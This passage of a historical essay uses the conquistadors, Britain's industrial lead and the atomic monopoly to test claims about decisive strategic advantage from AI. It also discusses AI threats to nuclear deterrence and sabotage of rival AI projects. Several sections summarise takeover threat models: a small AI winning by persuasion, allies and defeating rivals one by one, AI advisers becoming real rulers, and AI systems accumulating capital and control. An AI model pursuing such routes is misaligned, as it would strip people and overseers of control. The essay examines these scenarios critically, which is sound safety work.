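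The allies had their own aims. *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala* (Smith, 2019) follows Restall in arguing that the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards against their rivals, beginning with a massacre in the neighbouring city of Cholula. Tlaxcala was unusual only in how many soldiers it sent. Gibson's 1953 lecture, *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, notes that several towns had joined Cortés before Tlaxcala did, that Huejotzingo and Chalco also sent soldiers, and that the Aztecs themselves fought for the Spaniards in later wars after their own defeat.

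In central Mexico, weaker powers combined against the leader they feared, the Aztec empire, and saw 500 foreigners as useful help. This complicates the expectation that such alliances will prevent a takeover, because they can also help a newcomer take over if people fear the existing power more.

### What Kokotajlo infers for AI

Kokotajlo argued against the view that an AI in one laboratory could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks of takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. The newcomer offers a better *Schelling point* than its rivals, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. It also defeats its rivals one at a time, and each victory brings allies for the next.

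He says the conquistadors succeeded with a tiny fraction of the world's resources and only somewhat better technology and cunning, even though they knew little about the places they invaded and fought each other a good deal. He infers that a small AI could take over in "mildly favorable circumstances" more easily than people suppose. It might need no new weapons, only better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence analysis and persuasion. He also suggests that the conflict might be between human factions. A faction with AI advisers could defeat the others, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who do not.

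Cortés's conquest of Mexico is a valid counterexample to the claim that a small actor must first outgrow everyone else. But by the end he needed close to equal numbers, and he got them because the Aztec Empire had enemies, such as the Tlaxcalans, who could field armies. An AI in a similar position would need allies with real power who expected to gain from its victory. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, those allies would have the example of the conquistadors to warn them.

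### The expeditions people forget

People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, so their cases are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo replies that three great conquerors from one small region in one generation can hardly be a coincidence. He started with two, predicted a third, and found Afonso de Albuquerque after 20 minutes of searching. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He too relied on local allies, but no epidemic helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

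Afonso's case is good evidence that disease was not always necessary. It is a weaker answer to the selection problem, because someone who searches for successful conquerors will find only successful ones. When a listener at Kokotajlo's talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. With Cortés and Pizarro as the two successes, the success rate would be between one in four and one in seven. Kokotajlo fairly pointed out that the Americas had no other empires of that size for the other parties to attack.

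Still, some of the failures are informative. Two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors routed a Spanish expedition under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Both expeditions had much the same weapons as Cortés, but neither had a local ally like Tlaxcala to retreat to.

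An empire can fall even if each expedition against it will probably fail, because it has to survive every attempt. If each expedition has a one-in-seven chance of success and the chances are independent, ten expeditions have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one conquest. The same arithmetic would apply to AI takeover if many systems could try and each failure left the others free to try again, but not if the first failure led governments to shut the others down.

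### How the Crown dealt with the conquerors

Spanish rule lasted about three centuries in both countries, so the advantage was durable, but it went to the Crown rather than to the conquerors. The Crown made Cortés governor in 1522 and suspended him four years later. It then gave him a noble title and large estates but never reinstated him, and in 1535 it sent a viceroy to rule in the king's name. In Peru, rival conquerors killed Pizarro in 1541.

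The main reward for a conqueror was an *encomienda*, a grant of the tribute and labour of a native community. In 1542 the Crown issued the New Laws, which would have stopped conquerors from leaving these grants to their heirs. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt in Peru, and his army killed the viceroy. The Crown gave way on inheritance, but it also sent an envoy who won over many of Gonzalo's followers with offers of pardon, then defeated and executed him in 1548.

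The conquerors depended on Spain for reinforcements and for legal title to what they had taken, and any of them could gain the king's favour by turning on the others. So although a small group carried out the takeover, the Spanish state ended up with the power. Shulman expected a similar outcome if a firm made a decisive breakthrough in AI.

### What the allies received

Nobody at the time wrote down what Cortés promised the Tlaxcalans. Tlaxcala's city council first recorded its version in 1562, and in 1565 it put 24 questions to seventeen Spanish veterans. In one of them, reproduced in *Informe de los méritos de la ciudad de Tlaxcala* (Guzmán Ortiz, 2021), the council asked whether Cortés, while his men were recovering in Tlaxcala in 1520, had promised its lords Cholula and several other towns, a share of everything he conquered, control of a fortress in Mexico City, and permanent freedom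 from tribute for themselves and their descendants.

The petitioners had an obvious reason to make the terms sound better than they were. Gibson thinks they also left the battles of 1519 out of their account to the king. But in 1575 King Philip II accepted that Cortés had made the promise about tribute, so for that part at least, the city's word is not the only evidence.

Tlaxcala did receive some privileges and honours. Cortés did not grant it as an *encomienda*, and the Crown later confirmed that it would never be granted as one. Tlaxcala's own nobles continued to govern it, and in the 1560s it escaped reforms that weakened native lords elsewhere. It also received eight coats of arms and the title of "very noble and very loyal city", among other honours. Tlaxcala's council had to ask for nearly all of this, and paid for six journeys to Spain between 1527 and 1585 to make its requests.

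The city got almost no relief from tribute. From 1522, the year after the victory, it owed 8,000 *fanegas* of maize a year (a *fanega* is roughly a bushel and a half). The king granted a full exemption in May 1585, but by then officials had renamed the tribute an "acknowledgement", and the treasury went on collecting it. In 1590 the king promised not to raise the payment for thirty years, but in 1593 the viceroy imposed a new payment. Smith counts the exemption as at least a partial success for the city's campaign, but people still had to pay after it was granted, which better supports Gibson's view that historians have greatly exaggerated the importance of these privileges.

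Gibson's account of the century also suggests why the city's position weakened. Around 1550 there were still many native people and few Spaniards, and the Crown found the council useful for keeping order and collecting maize. By 1600 epidemics had killed much of the native population, while more Spaniards and people of mixed descent had arrived and were taking land. When the council could no longer pay, the authorities imprisoned its officials. Disease may therefore have been more important in ending the bargain with the allies than in winning the war.

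The city got another chance to bargain when a viceroy wanted settlers for the dangerous northern frontier. He asked for 1,000 married men in 1560, and the council refused. It eventually sent 400 families in return for a promise of ten or twelve years without tribute. According to Guzmán Ortiz, the Crown provided two years of support and a slight reduction in compulsory labour.

Other allies fared no better. Ten years after the conquest, Huejotzingo was already in a lawsuit against colonial officials over tribute, and the *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531* survives from that case. In the Council of Huejotzingo's *Letter to the King of Spain* (1560), its leaders begged for relief from a much heavier burden. Part of the ruling family of Texcoco, another large city, had also sided with Cortés. A text reprinted by Memoria Política de México includes a 1608 complaint that the descendants of Texcoco's kings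 were digging and ploughing to feed themselves and to pay the same tribute as commoners.

The Tlaxcalans had the most bargaining power in the second half of 1520, when Cortés could not have survived without them, but they accepted promises in return for their help. After 1521 the Spaniards needed these allies less with every decade. A written contract would probably not have helped much. In 1585 the Tlaxcalans had a decree from the king, but they could not make the royal treasury obey it.

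## Britain's industrial lead

The Spaniards conquered two empires without out-producing them. Britain, the first country to industrialise, had a lead more like the one people expect from AI. It had better machines than its rivals, and for about a century its output per person grew faster than any other country's.

### How large the lead was, and how long it lasted

The United Kingdom's share of world manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to almost 23 per cent by 1880, according to a textbook table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

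| Share of world manufacturing (%) | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |

Britain passed China as the world's largest manufacturer around 1860. If the shares changed evenly between the dates in the table, the United States passed Britain in about 1892, so Britain led for only about thirty years. Germany passed Britain between 1900 and 1913. *British Relative Economic Decline in the Aftermath of German Unification* (Crafts, 2020) gives the 1913 shares as 14.8 per cent for Germany and 13.6 per cent for Britain. Estimates of Britain's peak share vary. A table from Fordham University gives Britain 31.8 per cent of world industrial production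 in 1870, though its 1913 figure of 14 per cent is close to Crafts's.

Because Britain was a small country, its lead in industrial output per person was larger and lasted longer than its lead in total output. The economic historian Paul Bairoch compiled an index of industrial output per person, which Macmillan reprints. In 1860 Britain scored 64, the United States 21 and Germany 15. By this measure, the United States in 1880 was roughly 40 years behind Britain and Germany roughly 50, since Britain had reached their scores by about 1840 and 1830. By 1913 the United States had overtaken Britain, and Germany had reached three-quarters of the British score.

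Britain's lead had grown slowly. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per person rose by 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870, a rate that doubles it in about 145 years. He thinks Britain got ahead mainly because its economy shrank less often and less severely than others. Britain lost ground much faster. Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* gives annual growth in total output between 1870 and 1913 as about 1.9 per cent for Britain, 2.8 per cent for Germany and 3.9 per cent for the United States. The British and American economies were almost the same size in 1870, but by 1913 the American one was 2.3 times as large.

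In 1870 Britain had the highest output per person in the world apart from Australia, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (2016). Broadberry puts the United States ahead of Britain by the start of the twentieth century, although Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* points out that the date depends on the method. Projecting modern figures backwards suggests Britain was ahead of the United States for most of the nineteenth century, but direct comparisons of nineteenth-century incomes and prices contradict this. Germany took far longer to overtake Britain. Its output per person was 74 per cent of Britain's in 1913, and its output per worker did not pass Britain's until some time between 1950 and 1973.

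### Davidson's eightfold rise

In Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson writes that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States from a quarter of world output to about 70 per cent. But according to a footnote, Britain's rise is measured from 1500 to 1900, a much longer period than the industrial revolution.

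On Maddison's figures, Britain's share of world GDP rose from 1.1 per cent in 1500 to 2.9 per cent in 1700, 5.2 per cent in 1820 and 9.1 per cent in 1870, then fell to 8.3 per cent by 1913. The share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but it had already grown about two and a half times by 1700, before Britain had factories or useful steam engines. From 1700 to 1870 it roughly tripled.

Davidson starts with a one-to-three ratio of American output to the rest of the world's and multiplies the American side by eight. Multiplying by 3.2 gives the United States just over half of world output, and using Britain's rise from 1820 to 1870 gives it 37 per cent. The choice of dates matters because Davidson's argument depends on the leader, or its trading bloc, producing more than half of world output. The British case does not show that a leader would reach that share.

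### How the machines got out

Britain tried to keep its technology at home. In 1719 Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and set a penalty for anyone who tried to entice them abroad. The government was then most worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to a book extract from Grove Atlantic. Later in the century foreign spies began targeting the new textile machines, and Parliament also banned the export of tools and machinery.

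There were few reliable textbooks or journals at the time, so the best way to steal a technique was to bribe somebody who knew it. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes the career of John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. He worked for the French government for several decades, collecting samples and tools and persuading English workmen to move to France. Others left on their own initiative. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the machine designs, sailed to the United States in 1789, and had copies running in Rhode Island within two years. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

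Countries trying to catch up with Britain needed skilled British workers as well as machines. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that a machine or a set of drawings was often not enough without someone who knew how to set the machine up and keep it working. Machines were also smuggled out of Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about the historian David Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance. The post contrasts this with today, when many foreign firms take great care to obey American export restrictions, such as those on AI chips.

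Many British manufacturers opposed the bans, partly because they lost customers and partly because foreigners who could not buy British machines would try harder to develop their own. Parliament let artisans emigrate from 1824 but did not lift the ban on exporting machinery until 1843, so for nineteen years a mechanic could legally go abroad to build a machine that he could not legally ship there. Jeremy (1977) concludes in *Damming the Flood* that the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

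Secrecy may not have been the main protection for Britain's lead. Broadberry describes an argument by the economic historian Robert Allen that the early machines were profitable in Britain because wages were high and coal was cheap. Suppose an engine burns £60 of coal a year and saves £100 in wages. In a country where coal costs twice as much and wages are half as high, the same engine burns £120 of coal to save £50, so it would lose money even if it were free. If British engineers then cut its fuel use by two-thirds, the foreign owner would spend £40 to save £50, and the engine would be worth copying. On this account, Britain's own improvements helped to end its lead because they made the technology profitable in more places.

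Jeremy, in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, found something similar around Philadelphia between 1770 and 1820. Entrepreneurs there adopted only parts of the British technology. Market conditions and technical constraints, as well as official efforts to help or hinder the entrepreneurs, affected their choices.

As other countries' industries caught up, Britain stayed rich and lost mostly relative power. Crafts cites an admittedly crude estimate by Deirdre McCloskey that the growth of foreign industry after 1870 had cost Britain at most 3.9 per cent of its national income by 1913, and probably less than 2 per cent. Germany accounted for about an eighth of the loss. British savers also gained from growth abroad. They invested 4.7 per cent of GDP abroad each year and 8 per cent at home, and by 1913 foreign property brought in 8.6 per cent of GDP.

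### China and the other great powers

While it lasted, the lead let Britain impose terms on much larger societies. In 1839 Chinese officials at Canton confiscated and destroyed opium that British merchants had been smuggling. Britain sent a fleet, beginning the First Opium War. The fleet included the *Nemesis*, a flat-bottomed iron steamer that could tow sailing warships against the wind and go up shallow rivers where Chinese commanders did not expect an attack. In July 1842 a British force of around ten thousand men took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangtze, and could now cut off the grain that fed Beijing. The next month the emperor's envoys signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

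On Maddison's figures, China's economy had been about six times as large as Britain's in 1820. Britain won because it could bring superior force to one vital point, while China could not threaten London. This victory is the strongest evidence that Britain's industrial lead gave it a decisive advantage. But the treaty gave Britain trading privileges and an island rather than control of China, which the Qing dynasty ruled until 1912. Britain did rule India, but it had begun that conquest before it industrialised, and it relied heavily on Indian soldiers, much as Cortés had relied on Tlaxcalans.

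The war also suggests that military power and industry supported each other. A passage in Robin Hanson's blog post *Britain Was Too Small* attributes the scale of the industrial revolution partly to military power, which gave British manufacturers easy access to markets in Europe, the Americas and Asia.

None of this worked against the other great powers. In 1870, when Britain's share of world output was close to its peak, France and Germany together produced over 40 per cent more than Britain. Britain had the strongest navy but a small army. In the Crimean War of 1853–1856 it fought Russia alongside France, which sent more troops. In 1864 it had no good way to stop Prussia and Austria from defeating Denmark.

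A country could also be far behind Britain in industry but less far behind in weapons. Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year lead had several times been enough to beat the whole world, and by Bairoch's index Germany was about 50 years behind Britain in 1880. But the index averages the whole economy, and a government can put its best engineers and much of its money into guns. Prussia had excellent steel artillery by 1870. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain had to hurry to build its own. The Chinese government of 1842 had done nothing comparable, which is probably why a technological lead mattered so much more against China than against Europeans.

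### Invention and adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States, rather than Germany, took over as the leading economy because it was better at spreading *general-purpose technologies*. These are technologies, like electricity or the computer, that can improve and find uses across most of the economy. Their gains take decades to arrive and go mainly to the country that spreads them most widely, even if another country invented them. Ding thinks these gains are larger than those emphasized by a common theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and collecting the profits before others catch up.

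Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install and adapt iron machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, while the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another. Ding credits this spread to American colleges and technical institutes that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the third, Japan took the lead in several electronics industries in the late twentieth century, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because American firms adopted computers more widely.

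Some of the evidence in Crafts fits this. By 1910 Germany had 25,000 university students of science and technology to Britain's 3,000, and by 1913 it held 34 per cent of the foreign patents granted in the United States, compared with Britain's 23 per cent. Germany was still a quarter poorer per person than Britain. American factories had cheap electricity and were rapidly installing electric motors.

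Broadberry finds that the movement of workers out of agriculture, together with gains in services, explains more of how the United States and Germany overtook Britain than any change in manufacturing, where the Americans were already ahead by 1870. In 1871 about half of American and German workers were in agriculture, compared with 22 per cent in Britain. Farm workers produced less than others, so a country could raise its average output per worker by moving them into other jobs. If half the workforce produces 50 each on farms and half produces 100 each elsewhere, the average is 75. If the share on farms falls to a quarter, the average rises to 87.5, even though nobody has become better at any job.

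Ding could reply that farms released workers partly because they had machines, and that new technology also changed offices and shops. That may be right, but it makes his theory harder to test, since almost any broad improvement would then count as diffusion. The cases better support his negative claim that being first to invent, or best at science, did not make a country the economic leader.

Economic leadership is also different from military power. Germany was poorer per person than Britain in 1914, yet it fought Britain, France and Russia at once for more than three years.

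### Who gained in Britain

The first large gains went to the owners of factories and other capital. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 37 per cent between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Wages began to keep up with productivity only around the middle of the century, so a worker who entered a cotton mill in 1800 might never have seen much benefit. According to Broadberry, people were also working more days a year than their ancestors had, and about a fifth of the population still lived at bare subsistence in the nineteenth century.

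Cheaper food helped later, after Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. The laws had taxed imported grain, which kept up landowners' rents. Landowners still dominated Parliament, but they were split, and enough of them voted for repeal.

In an essay, the blogger Beren asks why aristocrats lost their dominance when they had started with most of the capital and control of the political system. His main answer is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Factories and railways could earn far more than farmland, and the people who understood them were mostly newcomers. Landlords did not know how much a mill would earn on a given site, so they could not charge rents that captured all the profit, and industrialists reinvested what they kept. Even small losses compound, so if the old owners keep 90 per cent of their share in each round of growth, they have less than half of it after seven rounds.

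Beren uses this as a warning about AI. People might own all the capital at first and grow richer in absolute terms, while AI systems that run businesses gradually gain capital and control of their own.

British history supports the general point but not all of the explanation. In the 1870s a few thousand landowners still held more than half of England and Wales, and some had grown much richer from coal under their land or cities built on it. Cheap American grain then cut farm rents. Landowners also lost power for political reasons. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and in 1911 it took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws. Most families kept their property and had several generations to buy railway shares or marry into industrial fortunes. Owners of capital in an economy that doubled every year would have much less time to adjust.

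## The American atomic monopoly, and whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The United States gained its lead in atomic weapons suddenly, whereas Britain's industrial lead had grown slowly and never let it dictate to the other great powers. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. No other state had one until the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that during those four years, and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme.

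### A small and awkward arsenal

The American government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades. The Department of Energy (1993) eventually published yearly totals, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for the same years.

| American nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 299 |
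| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |

The two series differ by as much as a factor of three, but both show a very small arsenal until 1948. The bombs were also hard to use. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian successor to the wartime Manhattan Project, told President Truman that it had no assembled bombs. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days.

*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs, and they needed bases in Britain or elsewhere abroad to reach most Soviet targets. After Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force, he ordered a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

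In September 1945, air force planners estimated that the United States needed at least 123 atomic bombs, and preferably 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought this was excessive. But according to Department of Energy figures, the country did not have 123 until 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

### What a strike could have achieved

In May 1949 a committee of six officers gave the heads of the American armed services a secret report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). It estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because other officers were studying the chances of delivery.

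Even so, the committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by only 30 to 40 per cent, and thought the Soviet Union could repair the damage unless further attacks followed. The attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet government surrender or lose control of its people. Most Soviet citizens would probably become more willing to fight, since the bombing would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers. This seems right, given that the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany and still won.

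The Soviet army could also still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would slow only later as fuel and equipment ran short. Harmon and colleagues nevertheless thought the bomb was the only way to do serious damage quickly, and wanted the United States to be ready to use it early in any war. The service chiefs broadly agreed, though they regarded the findings about morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle.

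The United States therefore could not have dominated the world with the arsenal it had. The Soviet Union had no way to bomb American cities, but it could overrun America's allies, and that threat deterred the United States to some degree even before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. The monopoly also did not make Soviet leaders very compliant. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs.

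Bostrom's suggestion is more plausible because it includes an all-out build-up first. The United States built 4 bombs in 1947 and 264 in 1950. If it had built 264 a year from 1947, it would have had about 800 by the end of 1949. Some of the increase came from better designs tested in 1948, so effort alone could not have produced that many so early. Still, a determined government could perhaps have destroyed the Soviet Union as an industrial power by about 1950, though this would have killed many millions of people and meant a war in Europe. It would then have had to find and stop nuclear work across a vast hostile country, and do the same wherever else a programme appeared. The United States could perhaps have gained a decisive advantage, but this would have required far more than being the only country with the bomb.

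The American arsenal was also at its weakest while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. By 1952 the United States had 841 weapons with about twelve times the explosive power of its 1949 stockpile, but by then the Soviet Union had atomic bombs too. Norris argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each later American advance, such as the hydrogen bomb and more accurate missiles, so the United States could never keep its superiority or make use of it.

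### Negotiation, spying and the Soviet test

Bostrom also imagined a gentler route, in which the United States used its monopoly to negotiate a strong international government. The closest attempt was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants and inspect all other nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

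The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, so that countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and discuss controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement. Each side asked the other to take the greater risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs and would always know how to make more.

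Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and train people to run them. The United States also revealed a good deal openly. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and an official American report published in August 1945 described the main methods of producing the material for one.

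Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that American decisions about diplomacy, troop deployments and demobilisation depended on how long the monopoly would last. Groves expected it to last up to 20 years, while many scientists said about five. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

In Bostrom's table of technology races, the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was four years for the atomic bomb (1945 and 1949), one year for the hydrogen bomb (1952 and 1953), one year for satellites (1957 and 1958, with the Soviet Union first), and five years for missiles carrying several warheads aimed at separate targets (1970 and 1975). The Soviet device of 1953 was only a partial hydrogen bomb. These gaps suggest that a determined superpower could usually catch up within five years.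 But they measure the time between first successes, and in 1945 the first success came several years before the weapon was available in useful numbers. If AI-designed weapons also take years to build, a rival could catch up before the leader has enough of them to matter.

### Why retaliation stands in the way

The world is harder to dominate today because several states have a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. They get it by hiding weapons on submarines, moving them on trucks, protecting them in underground silos, or keeping bombers ready to take off.

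Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the United States might eventually win a war with China, but would not fight one if it might lose a major American city. They conclude that AI could provide a decisive military advantage only if it let its owner stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. A country could have much better factories, drones and codebreakers than its rival and still be unable to do this.

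Governments have sometimes deliberately protected each other's ability to retaliate. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences for this reason. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favour nuclear forces that an enemy could not reliably destroy in a first strike, so that neither would gain much by attacking first.

### How AI might weaken deterrence

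*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several technologies that AI might make possible and that could undermine a nuclear deterrent, but it does not estimate how likely each one is. We can partly judge the difficulty by what each technology would have to achieve.

One possibility is a "transparent ocean", in which an attacker can locate the enemy's submarines. Light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so searchers mostly rely on sound. AI could help by combining faint signals from many sensors, but enough sensors would first have to be in the right places. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area larger than England a day after its last sighting. The attacker would also need to find nearly all of the submarines at once. If an enemy has eight at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, the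 chance of getting all eight is about 66 per cent. If the chance for each is 99 per cent, the chance of getting all eight is about 92 per cent, and one surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

Launchers on land are probably easier to find, because satellites and drones can photograph them and AI can search the images quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that better intelligence like this could make a preventive strike more feasible. (The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.) But a launcher that drives away at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 25 kilometres by the time a missile arrives half an hour later. The attacker would need to track it until impact or have weapons close by. The defender can also use tunnels and decoys, and use AI to work out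 what the attacker's satellites are likely to detect.

Missile defence has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to shoot down Soviet missiles, never produced an impenetrable defence. AI might help distinguish warheads from decoys or design better interceptors, but the country would still have to build and deploy them. A defence that stopped 98 per cent of 500 incoming warheads would still let ten through.

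These technologies are more worrying in combination than individually. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads. A first strike that destroys 90 per cent leaves 100, and a defence that stops 90 per cent of those lets ten through. If both figures rise to 99 per cent, the expected number that get through falls to 0.1. An attacker with both submarine detection and missile defence might therefore not need either to be perfect, provided they failed for unrelated reasons.

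An attacker could also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. To do this by hacking, it would need to break into many separate systems, keep its access secret and use all of it at the right moment, without being able to rehearse against the real target. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their government. Every British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if that happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that fast autonomous weapons could attack command centres as well as the nuclear weapons themselves. They cite research by Max Smeets to show that cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects, even in wars between countries that are good at them. But that record comes mostly from human hackers, so it is limited evidence about what much more capable AI could do.

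Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine a "fog of war machine" that deceives an enemy about what is happening. The deception could delay retaliation, but it could convince a nervous government that an attack had begun.

That danger exists even if the technology does not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, citing Geist and Lohn (2018), note that the mere impression that a rival can find one's weapons might undermine deterrence. A government that fears losing its missiles has reason to prepare to launch them at the first warning, and to take ambiguous warnings more seriously. AI is likely to make deterrence less stable before it gives anyone a way around it, because a frightened government may act on much weaker evidence than an aggressor would need to be almost certain of escaping retaliation.

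### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they published their strategy. They distinguish two levels of military advantage. With *subnuclear dominance*, a state could overpower its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. It might have far better drones, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys another country's infrastructure. A state with a *strategic monopoly* would have no need to fear retaliation, and its rivals would be at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

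Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence could lead to a strategic monopoly because it would speed up all later military research. They predict that if one state tried to build it, rivals would sabotage the project, fearing either that the state would succeed and dominate them or that it would lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

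A state could begin the sabotage by spying on the developers' messages, then secretly corrupt the training of a model. Engineers might mistake this for an ordinary failure, because training runs often go wrong. If that did not work, the state could openly attack the computers or their power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leader could put its data centre deep underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect construction to take three to five times as long as usual. Rivals could bribe an insider or sabotage the site before it was finished.

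They admit the arrangement would need maintenance. They say states should make clear what they would attack and how, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that no state bombs a facility that only runs a commercial chatbot. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for agreements on verification rather than something that could last for decades.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. A state that relies on sabotage must instead act before the danger is obvious, and decide which of a rival's many training runs it cannot allow to finish. If AI improves gradually, there may never be a day when attacking a nuclear-armed country seems better than waiting another month.

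The historical evidence for the prediction is also limited. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. The Soviet Union, when it was behind, stole the American bomb design and copied it.

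Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that such a regime would be stable only while states can see into one another's AI projects and sabotage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for foreign governments to get in. They think these conditions probably hold now, since training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they doubt that anyone can be sure this will last. They rate the risk of war under this regime as high.

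Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly object that sabotage could delay progress but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would continue to reduce the size of the data centre needed. Projects might also use AI to fix their own security flaws. If hacking and bribery stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left, which they might fire at the wrong building. Deterrence also fails if one government does not believe in it, or does not realise that its rival does.

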